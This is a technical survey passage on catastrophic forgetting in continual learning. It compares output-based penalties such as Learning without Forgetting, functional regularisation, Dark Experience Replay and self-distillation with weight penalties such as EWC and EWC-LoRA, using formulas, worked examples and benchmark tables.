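Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, argue that a network's predictions matter more than its weights, and that very different weights can produce the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes many weights but no output, so a weight penalty would discourage the swap while an output penalty would not. However, an output penalty needs inputs on which to compare the old and new predictions, and it protects the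 old behaviour only on those inputs and similar ones.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far apart two predictions lie is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If the earlier model gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the new model gives it $q_k$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose the old prediction for an image with two possible classes is (0.9, 0.1) and the new one is (0.6, 0.4). The divergence is

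$$0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

The penalty is zero only when the two predictions are identical. Swapping their order changes its value to 0.311. With the old prediction first, the penalty is largest when the new model gives a low probability to a class that had a high probability under the old model.

### How output and weight penalties are related

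For a small change to a single weight, as the section on EWC noted, the KL divergence is about half the Fisher information times the squared change. The same holds for all the weights together. Let $\theta^*$ be the anchor's weights and $\delta$ the change. For one input $x$, the divergence is the average of $-[\log p_{\theta^*+\delta}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)]$ over labels $y$ drawn from the old predictions. Expanding this in a Taylor series gives a term with the slope of $\log p$ and a term with its curvature. As in the derivation of EWC, the average slope is zero and the average curvature is minus the Fisher information. What remains is

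$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\theta^*} \,\|\, p_{\theta^*+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F(x)\, \delta$$

Averaged over the old task's inputs, this is EWC's penalty with the interactions between weights still included. EWC therefore approximately penalises changes in the model's outputs on the old inputs, without storing those inputs.

The approximation holds only for small changes. In the earlier example of a network whose single weight is the logit for one of two classes, an old probability of 0.9 gives a Fisher information of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.

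| New probability | Change in the weight | KL divergence | Half the Fisher-weighted squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.891 | −0.10 | 0.00046 | 0.00045 |
| 0.6 | −1.79 | 0.226 | 0.144 |
| 0.1 | −4.39 | 1.758 | 0.869 |
| 0.999 | +4.71 | 0.367 | 0.998 |

The weight penalty is half the true divergence when the prediction flips from 0.9 to 0.1, but nearly three times the true divergence when the network only becomes more confident. These errors arise because the importances are fixed at the old weights and so cannot follow the network's sensitivities as the weights move, which Wiest lists as a limitation of both EWC and his own variant. An output penalty instead recomputes its gradient from the current predictions at every step.

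The two penalties also differ in how strongly they resist change. The slope of the KL divergence with respect to the logit is the new probability minus the old one, so in this example its size can never exceed 0.9. The slope of the weight penalty is 0.09 times the distance from the old value, so it grows without limit. If the new loss is steep enough, a network can therefore move a long way under an output penalty, whereas a weight penalty eventually stops it.

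### Learning without Forgetting

*Learning without Forgetting* (LwF; Li and Hoiem, 2016) applies an output penalty using only the new task's data. It works on a network with shared layers and a separate output layer for each task. Adding a task takes four steps.

1. Run every new training image through the old network and record the probabilities it gives to the old classes.
2. Add an output layer for the new classes, with random weights.
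3. Train only this new layer until it converges, keeping all other weights frozen.
4. Unfreeze the other weights and train the whole network on

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{old}}, \qquad L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_k p'_k \log q'_k$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new labels. $L_{\text{old}}$ compares the network's current probabilities for the old classes with the recorded ones. It equals a KL divergence plus a constant, so the two have the same gradient. Hinton and colleagues proposed this technique, knowledge distillation, for training a small network to imitate a larger one. Li and Hoiem set $\lambda_o$, the penalty strength, to 1 in most of their experiments.

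The primes mark probabilities softened by a temperature $T$:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the prediction (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) becomes (0.70, 0.22, 0.07). Softening gives more influence to the small probabilities, which carry information about the similarities between classes that the old network has learned. Li and Hoiem chose $T = 2$ by trying several values on held-out data. Other reasonable measures of the distance between the old and new outputs worked almost as well.

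Their main experiments used AlexNet, an early image network, already trained on ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) or Places365 (365 kinds of scene). Each cell gives the final accuracy on the old task, then on the new one.

| Method | ImageNet, then bird species | Places365, then bird species | ImageNet, then handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.9% / 57.0% | 43.3% / 35.8% | 47.0% / 99.3% |
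| Old layers frozen | 57.0% / 52.5% | 51.7% / 22.5% | 57.1% / 98.5% |
| LwF | 54.7% / 57.7% | 47.9% / 34.8% | 49.8% / 99.3% |
| Joint training | 55.3% / 56.6% | 50.2% / 36.3% | 57.0% / 99.3% |

Freezing the old layers preserves the original accuracy on the old task, so the gap between that row and each of the others measures forgetting. When the ImageNet network was retrained on birds, its accuracy on ImageNet fell 6.1 points with fine-tuning and 2.3 with LwF, so the penalty prevented about 60% of the forgetting. When it was retrained on digits, accuracy fell 10.1 points with fine-tuning and 7.3 with LwF, so the penalty prevented less than 30%. Li and Hoiem included the digits because they expected LwF to do badly on images so unlike the old ones.

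On four of Li and Hoiem's seven pairs of tasks, LwF learned the new task slightly better than fine-tuning, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. They had not expected this, and they attribute it to the old outputs generally restraining the new training. LwF also gave a better trade-off between the old and new tasks than a penalty on weight changes, which they tried at several strengths. That penalty treated every weight equally, so the test doesn't show how LwF compares with EWC.

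In a longer sequence of tasks, the loss has one distillation term for each earlier output layer. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) uses this form, with a temperature of 2 and a weight of 1 throughout. Before each new task, Li and Hoiem used the latest network to record the outputs for all old tasks again, so any drift becomes part of the next target. In their tests, LwF's performance on the old tasks fell behind that of joint training as more tasks were added.

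### Why the choice of inputs matters

The earlier two-weight example shows what goes wrong when the new inputs differ from the old ones. The network's output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The old task has the input $(1, 1)$ and the correct output 2, so its loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$. The new task has the input $(1, 0)$ and the correct output 3, so its loss is $(w_1 - 3)^2$. Training on the old task ended at the weights $w_1 = w_2 = 1$.

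A squared output penalty at the old input equals the old loss, so training reaches $(3, -1)$, which solves both tasks. At the new input, the network outputs $w_1$ and the old network output 1, so the penalty becomes $(w_1 - 1)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, training then ends at $(2, 1)$, where both losses are 1, the same as with the uniform weight penalty. The penalty at the new input resists the change that the new task needs and does not constrain the sum of the weights. LwF avoids this conflict by giving each task its own output layer, but it still cannot test the shared layers on old inputs.

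An experiment by Li and colleagues, who built the LibContinual software, supports this. They combined five image datasets, including photographs, handwritten digits and house numbers, into a class-incremental sequence. When each task contained the classes of one dataset, LwF's final accuracy was 39.8%. When they shuffled the classes so that each task mixed several datasets, it rose to 54.9%. EWC, which does not use new inputs in its penalty, rose only from 26.2% to 28.7%. The standard deviations were about five points, so only LwF's gain is clear. A likely reason for it is that mixed tasks contain images resembling most of the old ones, so LwF can check the old behaviour on a wider range of inputs.

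### Gaussian processes and stored inputs

Someone who can keep a few old examples can penalise changes in the model's outputs on those examples. Titsias, Schwarz and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning with Gaussian Processes*, keep a small set of inputs from each task, which they call inducing points, and a probability distribution over the network's outputs on them.

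A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the outputs at any set of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian. A kernel sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. Titsias and colleagues compute the kernel from the inputs' features, the values that reach the network's last layer. This is equivalent to putting a Gaussian distribution on the last layer's weights and treating all earlier weights as fixed.

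After task $i$, the method stores a Gaussian $q(u_i)$ for the outputs $u_i$ at the inducing points and deletes the rest of the data. Training on task $k$ adds the penalty

$$\sum_{i<k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(u_i) \,\|\, p_\theta(u_i)\big)$$

where $p_\theta(u_i)$ is the prior that the network's current features imply for the same outputs. The stored distribution $q$ stays the same while $p_\theta$ changes with the features, so the penalty grows when new features make the old outputs implausible.

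Storing outputs also lets a method update the last layer when the features change. Suppose an old input has a single feature with value 2 and the task's output weight is 3, so the output is 6. If later training raises the feature to 4, the old weight gives 12. A method that stored the output 6 can recompute the weight as 1.5, which keeps the output at 6.

The choice of points matters most when there are few of them. Titsias and colleagues choose points from which the kernel can best reconstruct the other training inputs, which spreads the points out. When limited to ten images of digits, the method consistently chose one of each digit without using the labels.

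| Stored images per task, Permuted MNIST | Plain replay | Functional penalty, random points | Functional penalty, chosen points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.6% | 48.2% | 61.7% |
| 200 | 82.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

On the 50 alphabets of Omniglot, the functional penalty reached 72.0% with one stored image per character and 81.5% with two. Plain replay of the same number of images reached 42.7% and 57.2%. With one image per character, the functional penalty was only two points above online EWC, which reached 70.0% without storing any images. LwF reached 62.1%, less than either version of EWC, possibly because errors in its re-recorded targets build up over the 50 tasks.

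Titsias and colleagues took their figures for weight penalties from earlier papers, and at least one looks too low. They list EWC at 63.1% on Split MNIST, but van de Ven later measured about 99%. They list Synaptic Intelligence at 98.9%, which is higher than their own best result of 97.8%.

The Gaussian process can also help detect when a new task begins, and most penalty methods require this information. Its uncertainty returns to its prior level for inputs unlike its training data, so a sudden rise in uncertainty suggests that the task has changed. With one threshold for all datasets, this test detected every switch on Split MNIST without a false alarm. On Omniglot it detected 75% of the switches, and 71% of its alarms were correct.

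### Memorable examples and function-space inference

Pan and colleagues keep the examples where the loss curves most sharply as a function of the network's output. With two classes, this curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, so they keep the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The same factor weights each example in the exact Fisher information. Their method finds the examples to keep with one pass through the network and a sort, whereas Titsias and colleagues search over sets of points.

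Their penalty compares the list of outputs $m$ at the stored examples with the old outputs $m_{\text{old}}$. Its main term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m - m_{\text{old}})^\top K_{\text{old}}^{-1} (m - m_{\text{old}})$$

where $K_{\text{old}}$ describes how uncertain the old outputs were and how they vary together. If an old output had a variance of 0.01, a shift of 0.2 costs 2. With a variance of 1, the same shift costs only 0.02. The penalty is therefore strict where the old model was certain. Unlike the kernel of Titsias and colleagues, $K_{\text{old}}$ depends on all the network's weights, which matters most early in a sequence when all of them are changing.

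Pan and colleagues wrote that functional penalties had rarely beaten weight penalties in practice, but found that their own did so consistently on standard benchmarks, including a split version of CIFAR.

*Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference* (2023) applies Bayes' rule to functions instead of weights. Variational inference replaces a posterior that is too complicated to compute with the closest member of a simpler family. Here the method looks for a distribution $q(f)$ over functions that maximises

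$$\mathbb{E}_{q(f)}[\log p(y \mid f)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(f) \,\|\, p(f)\big)$$

The first term rewards fitting the new data. The second penalises departure from the prior $p(f)$, which is the method's approximate posterior from the previous tasks. The penalty therefore covers the network's uncertainty as well as its predictions. To make the calculation manageable, the method treats each output as independent of the others. The methods of Titsias and of Pan have similar objectives. A computer can compare functions only at a finite set of inputs, so this approach still requires choosing those inputs.

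### Dark Experience Replay

A method that keeps old inputs loses the main advantage of a penalty, which is that the old data can be discarded, and becomes a hybrid of regularisation and replay. Titsias and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may suit cases where storing data is not feasible.

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, make the hybrid very simple. Ideally, the penalty would compare the network with the anchor from each earlier task on all of that task's data. Their method, Dark Experience Replay (DER), approximates this with a small memory of old inputs $x$ and the logits $z$ that the network gave for them:

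$$L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\big[\lVert z - h_\theta(x) \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the network's current logits and $\alpha$ is the penalty strength. Under mild assumptions, matching logits is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence. Buzzega and colleagues prefer logits because converting them to probabilities with the softmax function loses information. The squared distance also penalises shifts in strongly negative logits that hardly affect the prediction, a problem Liu and Chang criticised in Memory Aware Synapses.

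DER fills its memory by reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the memory, even when the total number of examples is not known in advance. Once a memory of size $M$ is full, the $n$-th example enters it with probability $M/n$ and replaces a random one. DER saves the network's logits for each example when it enters the memory, so the stored targets come from many versions of the network. This procedure does not require task boundaries. LwF instead takes its targets from a single earlier network and uses only new inputs.

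Logits saved just after an abrupt change of task can still be heavily biased towards the previous task. A variant called DER++ therefore also stores the true labels and adds the ordinary loss on them. Setting both penalty strengths to 0.5 worked reliably.

Buzzega and colleagues compared DER with eleven other methods on split image datasets and on 20 shufflings or rotations of MNIST, with ten runs each. DER or DER++ performed best in almost every setting, far ahead of online EWC and Synaptic Intelligence. LwF did worse than those two weight penalties on average. DER also improved calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

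### Results from 2025 and 2026

The ranking of output and weight penalties depends on the benchmark. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested 18 methods on recognising 54 types of radar signal across ten tasks. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over six runs. The replay methods stored 5,120 signals.

| Method | Task known, one pass over the data | Task known, five passes | Class-incremental, five passes |
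|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.2 | 25.3 | 0.9 |
| EWC | 51.3 | 59.3 | 0.9 |
| LwF | 52.8 | 67.0 | 8.3 |
| Replay | 59.1 | 67.3 | 40.5 |
| Replay with distillation | 61.7 | 71.9 | – |
| Joint training | 68.1 | 73.0 | 72.5 |

LwF was the best method that stored no data, and with five passes it nearly matched plain replay when the task was known. It beat EWC because it learned the new tasks better, even though by the end of the sequence its score on earlier tasks had dropped by an average of 11.1 points since the network learned them, compared with 1.2 for EWC. With a single pass, the difference between the two methods was within the variation between runs. LwF also used the least memory of all the methods, 29.6 MB including the network itself, which was half of what EWC needed.

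LwF still failed in class-incremental learning, though it did better than EWC, which scored the same as a network trained with no protection against forgetting. The old model has never seen the new classes, so matching its outputs can preserve distinctions among the old classes but cannot train the network to tell old classes from new ones.

Distillation remains useful when there are stored examples. Adding a KL penalty on the replayed signals improved plain replay by 2.6 points with one pass and 4.6 with five. This took almost no extra memory, because the method only has to store the old outputs with the inputs. In a class-incremental test, adding the same penalty to another replay method raised its score from 42.4 to 45.0, a gain of 2.7 points before rounding.

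Li and colleagues ran a stricter class-incremental test in 2025, with a single pass over the data and networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, LwF reached 26.6%, while EWC reached 10.0%, no better than guessing. On ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes, LwF scored 2.4% and EWC 1.5%. LwF beat EWC on all four datasets, but on the harder ones neither had learned enough for the difference to matter in practice.

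## Penalties in fine-tuning large pretrained models

EWC uses old training data to measure how important each weight is, and an output penalty uses old inputs to compare the original and fine-tuned models' predictions. People fine-tuning a language model without its original training text have to substitute other data, such as a public benchmark, and the penalty then protects mainly the abilities that those data exercise.

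A pretrained model also starts out good at many things. This helps a weight penalty work, because the weights may need to move only a little, but it means nobody can list every ability worth protecting.

### What a weight penalty costs in memory

A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 GB if each weight uses two bytes. Ordinary training with Adam needs about 56 GB at this precision, since it holds the weights, their gradients and two running averages per weight. EWC adds 14 GB for the anchor and 14 GB for the importances, which raises the total to 84 GB.

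Weight importances are also harder to estimate at this scale. *MSSR* (2026), which proposes a replay method for language models, describes the need for reliable importances across billions of weights as an obstacle to using weight penalties.

### Distance to the pretrained weights

The uniform penalty takes the least computation because it doesn't require estimating how important each weight is. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) computes it as the average squared distance of the trainable weights from their starting values.

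*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) protects only part of each weight matrix. Any matrix can be broken down into pairs of directions: it turns each input direction into a matching output direction and stretches it by some factor. The method penalises changes in how the matrix maps the $k$ most strongly stretched input directions onto their output directions:

$$\lambda \, \lVert U_k^\top (W - W^0) V_k \rVert^2$$

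Here $W^0$ is the pretrained matrix, the columns of $V_k$ and $U_k$ are the input and output directions, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Setting $k = 0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning, and setting $k$ to its largest possible value gives the uniform penalty.

The strongly stretched directions serve as a substitute for the Fisher information that needs fewer computing resources. In the first attention layer of three language models, a protected block covering 5% of the matrix contained about 20% of the total squared gradient, leaving about 80% outside it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and the default $k = 768$, the method stores 6.9 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million for a full copy.

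The experimenters fine-tuned instruction-following models on mathematics, then tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and six others covering science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | Training | Mathematics | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before fine-tuning | 17.6 | 41.6 |
| | No penalty | 25.7 | 43.3 |
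| | Rotation-preserving | 26.0 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Before fine-tuning | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| | No penalty | 37.8 | 52.7 |
| | Rotation-preserving | 39.2 | 53.4 |

Llama showed no forgetting on average, so the penalty had none to reduce. On Qwen, the penalty recovered about half of a small drop in performance on earlier tasks and also improved mathematics results. It took 6% more computing time than unpenalised training, while the uniform penalty took 11% more. Very large values of $k$ held back learning.

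### LoRA on its own

LoRA represents a weight matrix as $W = W^0 + AB$ and trains only the small matrices $A$ and $B$. If $W^0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner dimension, called the rank, is 8, then $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 entries, 0.4% as many as $W^0$.

Restricting fine-tuning to low-rank updates (LoRA) reduces forgetting even without a penalty. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a text model learned six classification tasks in turn. Forgetting was 24.2% with full fine-tuning and 1.7% with LoRA. But final average accuracy was also lower with LoRA, at 59.3% compared with 64.8%, so the LoRA model forgot less partly because it had learned less. On a sequence of four tasks, applying EWC to all the weights gave 15.5% forgetting and a final accuracy of 67.0%, the highest of the three.

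LoRA does not always prevent forgetting. In *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, LoRA without a penalty caused catastrophic forgetting in a model that finds relevant skills for AI agents.

### EWC-LoRA: a penalty on the product

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, combine the two methods. EWC-LoRA uses one pair of small matrices for all tasks and penalises the change they make to the full weight matrix:

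$$L_{\text{new}}(A,B) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,(AB)_{ij}^2$$

For each task, the method does the following.

1. Set $A$ to zero and $B$ to random values, so that the product starts at zero.
2. Train $A$ and $B$ on the new task with the penalty.
3. Run the task's data through the model and compute the importance of every entry in the full matrix.
4. Multiply the running total of importances by 0.9 and add the new ones.
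5. Add $AB$ to the weight matrix, then delete the task's data.

The frozen weights serve as the anchor, so a seven-billion-weight model needs 14 GB of extra storage instead of 28 GB. This storage does not grow with the number of tasks.

Computing importances for $A$ and $B$ separately is misleading, though it would take less computation because both matrices are tiny. Suppose the change to a single weight is the product $ab$, an earlier task ended at $a = b = 1$, and the weight has an importance of 1. By the chain rule, $a$ and $b$ then also have importances of 1.

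| New values of $a$ and $b$ | Change in the weight | Penalty on the weight | Separate penalties on $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

The separate penalties discourage a move that leaves the model exactly as it was, and they penalise too lightly a move that changes it a lot. For small changes, the weight moves by $\Delta a + \Delta b$, and the square of this contains the term $2\,\Delta a\,\Delta b$, which the separate penalties omit. Zheng and colleagues prove the same result for whole matrices. EWC-LoRA still ignores interactions between different entries of the full matrix, as ordinary EWC does.

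One comparison of the options used a pretrained image model and CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks of ten classes. Stability is 100% minus the average share of each task's best accuracy that the model had lost after the last task. Plasticity is the model's accuracy on each task just after learning it, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model trained on that task alone.

| Importances | Final accuracy | Stability | Plasticity | Extra memory |
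|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain LoRA) | 83.0% | 87.6% | 98.9% | 0 GB |
| Computed once, before training | 83.9% | 93.2% | 94.7% | 1 GB |
| Separate for $A$ and $B$ | 86.4% | 94.2% | 96.5% | 4 GB |
| For the full matrix (EWC-LoRA) | 87.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% | 6 GB |

All three penalties improved stability by similar amounts, and they differ mainly in how much they reduce plasticity. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weak result of the precomputed importances to noise from the frozen weights. That is hard to reconcile with their own proof that the gradient for the full matrix equals the gradient for its low-rank change. A likelier cause is that they computed these importances on the data of all ten tasks before the model had learned any of them, so the penalty restricts changes to the weights that later tasks need.

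On three other image benchmarks, EWC-LoRA beat plain LoRA by between 3.7 and 19.9 points, with $\lambda = 10^7$ throughout. On CIFAR-100, calculating the Fisher information exactly on 500 random examples gave 88.3%, slightly better than the 87.9% from the observed-label version. The best $\lambda$ for the exact calculation was a hundred times smaller, which fits van de Ven's warning against copying $\lambda$ between papers.

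The training set-up can matter as much as the penalty. In these experiments on ImageNet-R, split into ten tasks, plain LoRA reached 64.9% and EWC-LoRA reached 72.9%. In Wiest's test on the same dataset, LoRA without a penalty scored less than half of that 64.9%.

### EWC on language models

Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Meet World Models*, had already penalised the product $AB$, but with importances that they computed only once. They trained language models on records of activity in a simulated household, such as plans for chores and the paths of objects that people carried from room to room. They measured forgetting by perplexity on text from the pretraining collection, where lower perplexity means that the model predicts the next token better. The table shows their results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights.

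| Method | Perplexity | Tracking objects | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.120 | 30.8 | 22.7 |
| EWC on all weights | 4.995 | 96.0 | 55.7 |
| LoRA | 4.360 | 87.3 | 27.8 |
| LoRA with a KL penalty | 5.029 | 63.6 | 49.5 |
| EWC with LoRA | 4.193 | 85.9 | 28.9 |

Adding EWC to LoRA removed about 70% of the rise in perplexity and hardly changed the task scores. Fine-tuning all the weights with EWC made the model much better at counting, but it damaged general language ability more than any other method without a KL penalty. Xiang and colleagues did not report results for fine-tuning all of GPT-Neo's weights without a penalty, so the table doesn't show how much EWC helped in that setting.

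The poor result for the KL penalty is doubtful. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign from a KL divergence, so minimising it would push the two models apart. This may be a misprint, since another formula in the paper also lacks a minus sign, but the same error in the code would explain why the penalty made forgetting worse.

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to every weight of a two-billion-weight model while training it on Lithuanian web text. They had no access to the original training data, so they used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, to estimate how important each weight was. They tried six values of $\lambda$ from 0 to $10^{12}$ and tested the models on seven benchmarks in English and Lithuanian.

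Without a penalty, scores fell sharply, and even the Lithuanian scores often ended below their starting level. With EWC, the model kept its English ability on all seven benchmarks and improved in Lithuanian on five. Only when $\lambda$ was above about $10^6$ did it keep its ability to solve school mathematics problems, which the web text hardly covers. At $10^{12}$ the model barely changed.

The test did not include a uniform penalty, LoRA or a lower learning rate. It used a learning rate of 0.0002, while later work on models of two to 14 billion weights used between 0.000005 and 0.00005 for full fine-tuning. The unpenalised model may therefore have forgotten more than it needed to, and a lower learning rate might have given some of the same protection. The seven benchmarks also included MMLU.

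Zheng and colleagues tested EWC-LoRA on language models that learned four text classification tasks in three orders. EWC-LoRA's average accuracy was 76.4% with T5-large and 63.1% with a one-billion-weight Llama model. O-LoRA, which keeps each task's weight changes at right angles to earlier ones, reached 75.0% and 60.0%.

### Choosing which weights may change

EWC measures which weights matter to the old tasks, whereas PIECE, the method in *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zheng, 2025), measures which weights matter to the new task. It updates only the top 0.1%, which would be seven million weights in a model of seven billion, and freezes the rest. PIECE uses a mask instead of a penalty and needs neither old data nor stored importances from earlier tasks.

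One version, PIECE-F, ranks weights by their Fisher information on the new data. The other, PIECE-S, divides the size of a weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. Two examples with gradients of 3 and 3 give a score of 1, while gradients of 3 and −3 give 0. The Fisher information is 9 in both cases. PIECE-S therefore picks weights that the examples push in the same direction.

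The models learned eight tasks from the TRACE benchmark, with 1,000 training examples per task. HumanEval, a programming test, measured how much of their original ability they kept. The table shows the results for one of three task orders.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: new tasks | Llama 3 8B: programming | Qwen3 14B: new tasks | Qwen3 14B: programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 39.2 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 57.9 |
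| EWC | 33.0 | 0.0 | 47.2 | 58.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 33.1 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 58.5 |
| LoRA | 46.0 | 28.1 | 44.9 | 57.3 |
| PIECE-S | 49.1 | 32.3 | 49.4 | 59.2 |

Llama lost its programming ability completely under EWC. The paper attributes this to the lack of access to the original training data, without which the penalty has nothing that represents programming. Qwen kept its programming ability even without protection, but it was trained for one epoch per task and Llama for five. The amount of training thus affected forgetting more than the choice of penalty did. All the runs used a single random seed, and the LoRA model's score on the new tasks fell from 46.0 to 32.1 in another task order, so small differences in the table mean little.

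### Forgetting and the KL divergence from the original model

How much a fine-tuned model forgets may depend more on how far its predictions have moved than on how far its weights have. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found this in *RL's Razor* when they compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else wrote, with reinforcement learning, which lets the model write its own answers and rewards the correct ones.

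In one study, researchers trained dozens of copies of a three-billion-weight language model, some of them with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. Among models with the same score on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while the others lost many of them. The gap was widest in mathematics. The reinforcement learning reward included no penalty for moving away from the original model.

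To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem. They trained a network to recognise items of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. They then continued training on the digits only and measured how much the network forgot about clothing. For each candidate explanation, they fitted a curve and calculated how much of the variation in forgetting the curve accounted for.

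| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old predictions first | 96% |
| KL divergence, new predictions first | 93% |
| Squared weight changes, weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Squared changes in the network's internal signals | 55% |
| Absolute weight changes | 34% |

This KL divergence is between the original and fine-tuned networks' predictions on inputs from the new task, so measuring it requires no old data. In the language models, it explained 71% of the variation.

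The Fisher-weighted distance, which EWC penalises, predicted forgetting much less well, even though it used inputs from the old task. This is consistent with the weakness of a quadratic penalty far from the anchor. The result shows that two models at the same EWC distance can forget very different amounts, but not that EWC fails to reduce forgetting.

The finding supports penalties like Learning without Forgetting, which limits the KL divergence on new inputs. But Li and Hoiem found that this method worked poorly when the new images were very unlike the old ones. New inputs probably reveal damage to old abilities only if they use the same parts of the network as those abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues did not explain the mechanism or test the largest models.

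### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Many answers can be correct, and some are much closer than others to what the model would have produced without fine-tuning. Suppose any even digit counts as correct, and the network, when given a 4, assigns a probability of 0.50 to the digit 4, 0.09 to 8, 0.01 to 2 and the remaining 0.40 to odd digits.

| New prediction | KL divergence from the old prediction |
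|---|---|
| Drop the odd digits and rescale the rest to 0.833, 0.15 and 0.017 | 0.51 |
| Always 4 | 0.69 |
| Always 2 | 4.61 |

These values are calculated with the new prediction first. The first row is the closest correct prediction possible, and a model reaches it by sampling its own answers and keeping only the correct ones. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever answers the dataset contains, which may be as far away as the prediction with a value of 2. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for a right-or-wrong reward, a standard form of reinforcement learning ends at the closest fully correct solution. The proof assumes that the set of possible models is convex, which is not true of neural networks.

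Two experiments support the explanation. In the first, on the digit problem, supervised training on the closest correct predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the experimenters changed the KL divergence directly and forgetting changed with it. The second experiment varied whether a method trains on the model's own answers and whether it learns from wrong answers. Both methods that trained on the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they learned from wrong ones, so learning from mistakes doesn't explain reinforcement learning's advantage.

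### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but often only example answers are available. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for this case. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given the question and an example answer, while the student is given only the question.

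1. The student writes its own answer to the question.
2. The teacher, with the example answer in its prompt, assigns probabilities to every possible next token at each point in the student's answer.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, using the KL divergence as the loss.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

The loss has the form of an output penalty, but its target includes the new skill. In a test on tool use, the original model solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with an example in its prompt. The prompted model's KL divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

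In the main test, a Qwen model with seven billion weights learned one new task at a time. Each cell shows the model's score on the new task, then its average score on six benchmarks of earlier abilities.

| Training | Science questions | Tool use | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
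| Supervised, then a repair stage | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

The repair stage trains the model to match the original one again on general prompts. Without this stage, SDFT still kept more of the old abilities and learned the new tasks better. Some losses are not visible in the averages. After training on the science questions, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with SDFT and to 35.3 with supervised fine-tuning. When one model learned all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with SDFT, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost each skill as training on the next began.

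SDFT also taught the model new facts. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that depended on the facts only indirectly, it scored 98% with SDFT and 80% with supervised fine-tuning.

These comparisons do not include EWC, LoRA or a KL penalty on supervised fine-tuning, so a penalty that needs less computation might achieve some of the same retention. Shenfeld and colleagues also chose each method's settings using only its score on the new task, which favours settings that learn a lot and forget a lot. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds little theoretical difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning on a single task, which doesn't match the gains of four to seven points in the table.

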